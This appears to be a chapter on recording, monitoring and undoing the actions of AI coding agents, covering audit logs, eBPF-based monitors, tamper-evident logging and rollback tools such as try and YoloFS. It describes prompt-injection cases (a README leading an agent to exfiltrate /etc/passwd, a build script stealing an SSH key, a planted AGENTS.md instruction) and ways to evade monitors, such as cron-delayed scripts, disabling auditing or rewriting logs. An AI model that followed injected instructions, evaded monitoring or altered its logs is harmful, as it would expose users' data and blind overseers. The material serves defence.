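The first two records are usually in the session transcript. Claude Code saves each session's transcript on the user's machine, and Willison (2025) had accumulated 379 MB of them. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, so they would be gone if a company discovered a leak two months later. Anthropic warns that the transcripts are unencrypted and that any password a command prints stays in the file. Anyone who keeps transcripts longer therefore also has to protect them.

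Shell history is an unreliable record of what an agent did. Bash normally saves history only for interactive sessions, and harnesses tend to run commands non-interactively with `bash -c`, so the history file may contain none of the agent's commands. Even when history is saved, it lists only the lines entered, not the programs those lines started.

The Linux audit system works at a lower level. An administrator writes rules, and the kernel reports matching events, such as every program start or every attempt to open Dana's key. Each entry lists the process, its account, and the account that originally logged in, which stays the same even after `sudo`. If the agent runs under Dana's account, both accounts are Dana's. Detailed rules can slow a busy machine. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that traditional auditing adds overhead by transferring events out of the kernel, and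 that it is known to lose events.

A newer Linux feature, eBPF, lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and run them when chosen events occur. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and use memory safely. These programs can discard irrelevant events inside the kernel, which reduces the overhead.

On Windows, an administrator can turn on PowerShell's script block logging, which records the text of code as PowerShell processes it. If a script decodes a hidden string and runs the result, the log contains the decoded code. The log doesn't record what other programs do once PowerShell has started them, so the malicious build script wouldn't appear in it either.

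### Linking a request to its effects

None of these sources connects Dana's words to the system calls that followed. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to make this connection without changing the agent. The agent's messages to its model are encrypted on the network, so the monitor uses eBPF to copy them inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable. Other eBPF probes record program starts, file opens and network connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent and its descendant processes.

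AgentSight then looks for three signs that a model's reply caused an event:

- the process descends from the agent
- the event follows the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds
- a file name, address or command from the reply also appears in the system call.

A second model checks the combined trace for actions that don't fit the task. In one test, an agent had to download and build a program. The program's README file directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions to read `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's goal.

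AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. This slowdown is small enough for everyday use, but one detected attack is weak evidence of how many others it would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. The second model also reads text written by the attacker, who could try to mislead it.

A patient attacker can avoid all three signs. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to cron, the Linux program that runs jobs on a schedule. An hour later, cron starts the script. The new process doesn't descend from the agent, and it starts long after the model's reply.

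AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label. The label passes from the agent's process to any process it starts, then to the files those processes write, and later to any program that opens the files. When cron runs the script, the label identifies the exchange that produced the script. In a second test, one session planted an instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

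This tracking slowed the test tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. Labels can also spread until almost everything seems connected, which is a harder problem than the slowdown. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label for each independent prompt and keeps a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often AgentLoupe misses a real connection or reports a false one.

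Agent-Warden tracks processes and files in a similar way but doesn't read the model's messages. It added 0.2% to 3.5% to running times. It can show that a file came from the agent's work, but not which request led to it.

ExecWeave is more cautious. It links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and marks the link as an inference. Wong and Chen found that even this rule can pick the wrong process when the monitor misses the real one and records a similar one. Their portable monitor checks the machine at intervals, so it can miss programs that start and finish between checks, and a missing entry isn't evidence that nothing happened. It also slowed the three test workloads, typically by 62% to 409%.

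### Who can alter a log

Claude Code's transcripts and Dana's shell history are in her home directory, so an agent that runs commands there without a sandbox can edit or delete them. The Linux audit log normally belongs to root, which protects it from an ordinary account, but an agent that can use `sudo` freely could turn auditing off. Kernel tracing has a similar limit, and Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the kernel.

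*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes linking log entries in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash. Wong and Chen acknowledge that ExecWeave has this weakness when its logs and the file used to check them are in the same writable place. A company should therefore send each entry, or at least the latest hash, to another machine where the agent has no permission to delete anything.

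The proposed entries also record who was responsible for an action, which approval it relied on and how many times the agent had already used that approval. An auditor could then see that a single "always allow" had covered 300 commands. The entries also show whether a check used a fixed rule or a model's judgement.

Protecting a log in this way need not slow an agent much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logs that capture an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and that the organisations that deploy agents protect and monitor those logs.

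An attack can look like normal work even in an unaltered log. Anthropic warns that if a planted instruction leads an agent to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The company therefore favours inspecting tool output before the model reads it.

AgentSight's test suggests that investigators can sometimes do better, because its record included the web page that had misled the agent. Such a record helps when the monitor captures what the agent read and the resulting action is odd for the task. It would have been much less useful in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted setup prompt, where the action matched the request.

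Records of attacks can be dangerous because agents may read them. When Anthropic's staff shared that prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. A company that uses an agent to review its logs faces the same risk.

### Isolation against visibility

Claude Cowork's virtual machine (VM) hides an agent's commands from a company's security software. At first, Anthropic offered only logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream of events that a company can send to its own monitoring system. The events cover prompts, tool calls and errors, and record whether a user approved each action or Cowork allowed it automatically. All the events that follow from one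 prompt share an identifier.

Cowork exports nothing until an administrator supplies a destination. Even then, current versions send only metadata by default, such as a tool's name and whether the call succeeded. A separate setting adds the commands and file paths. Without these, the log has too little detail to explain an incident, but they can contain passwords and customers' names, so an administrator has to weigh their usefulness against the harm a leaked log could cause.

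For a command such as `cargo build`, the stream would also show only the command and its result, even at the fullest setting. Anthropic lists no event for the programs that the command starts inside the VM. A company could install a kernel monitor in the VM to record them, although a command that gained root there might be able to disable it.

Keeping a copy elsewhere at least protects the transcript. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta feature that lets Enterprise customers retrieve transcripts stored on a server. An agent that deletes files on Dana's laptop would not delete those copies.

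### From version control to snapshots

A good record can show Dana which files an agent damaged, but she needs the old contents to repair them. If she committed her work to Git before the session, she can restore it with one command. Git doesn't help with files outside the project, files she set it to ignore or changes she had not committed. Ignored files often include `.env`, which holds passwords and settings. An agent that can write to the `.git` folder can also destroy the saved history.

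Claude Code's built-in undo feature, rewind, backs up a file before one of the agent's editing tools changes it. However, Anthropic says rewind generally doesn't undo changes made by Bash commands, such as `sed -i`, which edits a file in place. Rewind therefore offers little protection against mistakes made through Bash, the tool that can do the most damage.

A filesystem snapshot can undo changes made by any program. The filesystems ZFS and Btrfs take snapshots without copying the whole disk. When a program later changes a file, they write the new data elsewhere and keep the old data. Restoring a snapshot of the whole disk brings back everything the agent deleted, but it also discards whatever Dana wrote in the meantime. To use snapshots, she would first have to move her files to one of these filesystems.

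### Holding changes with try

Another approach is to keep an agent's changes apart from the real files until someone accepts them. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, present a tool that does this for almost any Linux command. Dana could put `try` in front of her log cleanup:

```
try find /home/dana/app/logs -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete
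```

The command then runs as follows:

1. `try` creates an empty folder for changes and places it over the existing files as an overlay. Programs find the usual files at the usual paths, but anything they write goes into the new folder.
2. It starts `find` in separate namespaces, so that `find` works with this combined view.
3. When `find` deletes a log, the overlay adds a marker that hides the file. The original stays on the disk.
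4. When `find` finishes, `try` lists the deleted files and asks Dana whether to apply the changes. She can accept all of them, choose some or discard everything.
5. If she accepts, `try` deletes the originals. For new or edited files, it would move the new versions into place.

This gives `find` a realistic dry run, and `try` doesn't have to repeat the search when it applies the result. But `try` could still delete a new log that a server had put at the same path in the meantime.

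The same method works for commands that have no dry run of their own, such as `npm test`. Five scripts written by a language model took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long to run under `try` as they did directly. Several students have run whole agent sessions inside `try` and checked the changes at the end. Users often discarded changes when a command had written outside the expected folder or altered more files than expected.

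Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to protect against accidents, not malicious programs that try to get around it. A command can still use the network unless the user adds the `-x` option, and it can read Dana's SSH key unless she hides the file. In the malicious build, `try` would let her discard the new line in `~/.bashrc`, but the stranger would already have her key. Accepting only some changes can also leave a program with incompatible files.

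### A filesystem designed for agents

An overlay holds the combined result of a session, but an agent that makes a mistake in its tenth command needs to undo that command and keep the other nine. Adding a new layer for each command would allow this, but every layer makes finding files slower. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS, the standard Linux overlay, failed after about 50 layers. Renaming a large file in an overlay can also require copying the whole file.

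Their own filesystem, YoloFS, avoids both problems by storing a file's contents separately from its path. A table in memory links each path to an original file, a changed copy or nothing, so renaming a file changes only the table. YoloFS also keeps a journal of every change. A snapshot is a marker in this journal, and if a program changes a file after the marker, YoloFS keeps the earlier version. YoloFS can rebuild an old state from the journal when needed, so snapshots don't slow ordinary work.

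The researchers describe how this would work with the malicious `cargo build`:

1. The build script tries to read the SSH key. YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. The user refuses, so the script never gets the key.
2. YoloFS keeps any files the script changes in a separate store and leaves the originals alone.
3. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the changes and the blocked read.
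4. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries another dependency.
5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or rejects them.

The agent can't accept its own changes or answer its own permission requests. Returning to a snapshot leaves the journal intact, so the user can still examine what the agent undid. This is an advantage over a ZFS rollback, which discards later changes along with any evidence they contain.

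Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly damaged files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of them. In one of those eight, a code-checking program deleted two files, which the agent found unusual for that kind of tool. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and, in the other, asked the user before proceeding.

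In the remaining three projects, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. In one, an installer replaced the user's settings with defaults, and the agent judged this safe. YoloFS still held the changes for review, but a person would have had to notice the problem to save the files. The result is promising evidence that agents can correct mistakes when they receive a list of effects. But the researchers designed the damage themselves, and each project had at most 41 lines of code. In a large project, a harmful change might be one of thousands of changes.

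On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of times a user had to respond fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, the same as with Codex. A program approved every request, so the test measured how often users would be interrupted, not whether they would refuse the right requests.

YoloFS read and wrote a large file at nearly the same speed as an ordinary Linux filesystem. In a test that included building the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to apply changes to more than 100,000 files. Nobody can check that many files one by one, so reviewing a large build requires grouping the expected output and highlighting anything else.

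### What cannot be undone

These tools restore files on one machine. Once an action has affected another person or system, Dana can often only limit the damage.

| Action | What Dana can do afterwards | What she may not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Sending her SSH key to a stranger | Replace the key on every server | Anything the stranger has already copied |
| Paying the wrong account | Ask for a refund | The money, if the recipient or bank refuses |
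| Emailing customers by mistake | Send a correction | The privacy of what they have read |
| Deleting a remote branch | Upload it again from someone's copy | Work that nobody else had copied |
| Deleting a production database | Restore a backup | Changes made since the backup |

Some remote systems can hold changes for review, as YoloFS does. In PostgreSQL, a transaction keeps changes provisional until the client commits them. When Dana's agent corrected the shipping price for Norway, it could have made the change in a transaction and reported how many rows it affected. If it had changed every country's price by accident, the row count would have shown the mistake, and a rollback would have restored the old prices before any customer could see the new ones.

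Payments and messages usually cannot be withdrawn once they leave the company. A harness can first hold them in a queue, where they can still be cancelled, for a few minutes or until someone approves them. This delays legitimate work, and it helps only if the agent has no other way to send them. An agent with a shell, network access and the password to the mail server could bypass the queue with one `curl` command.
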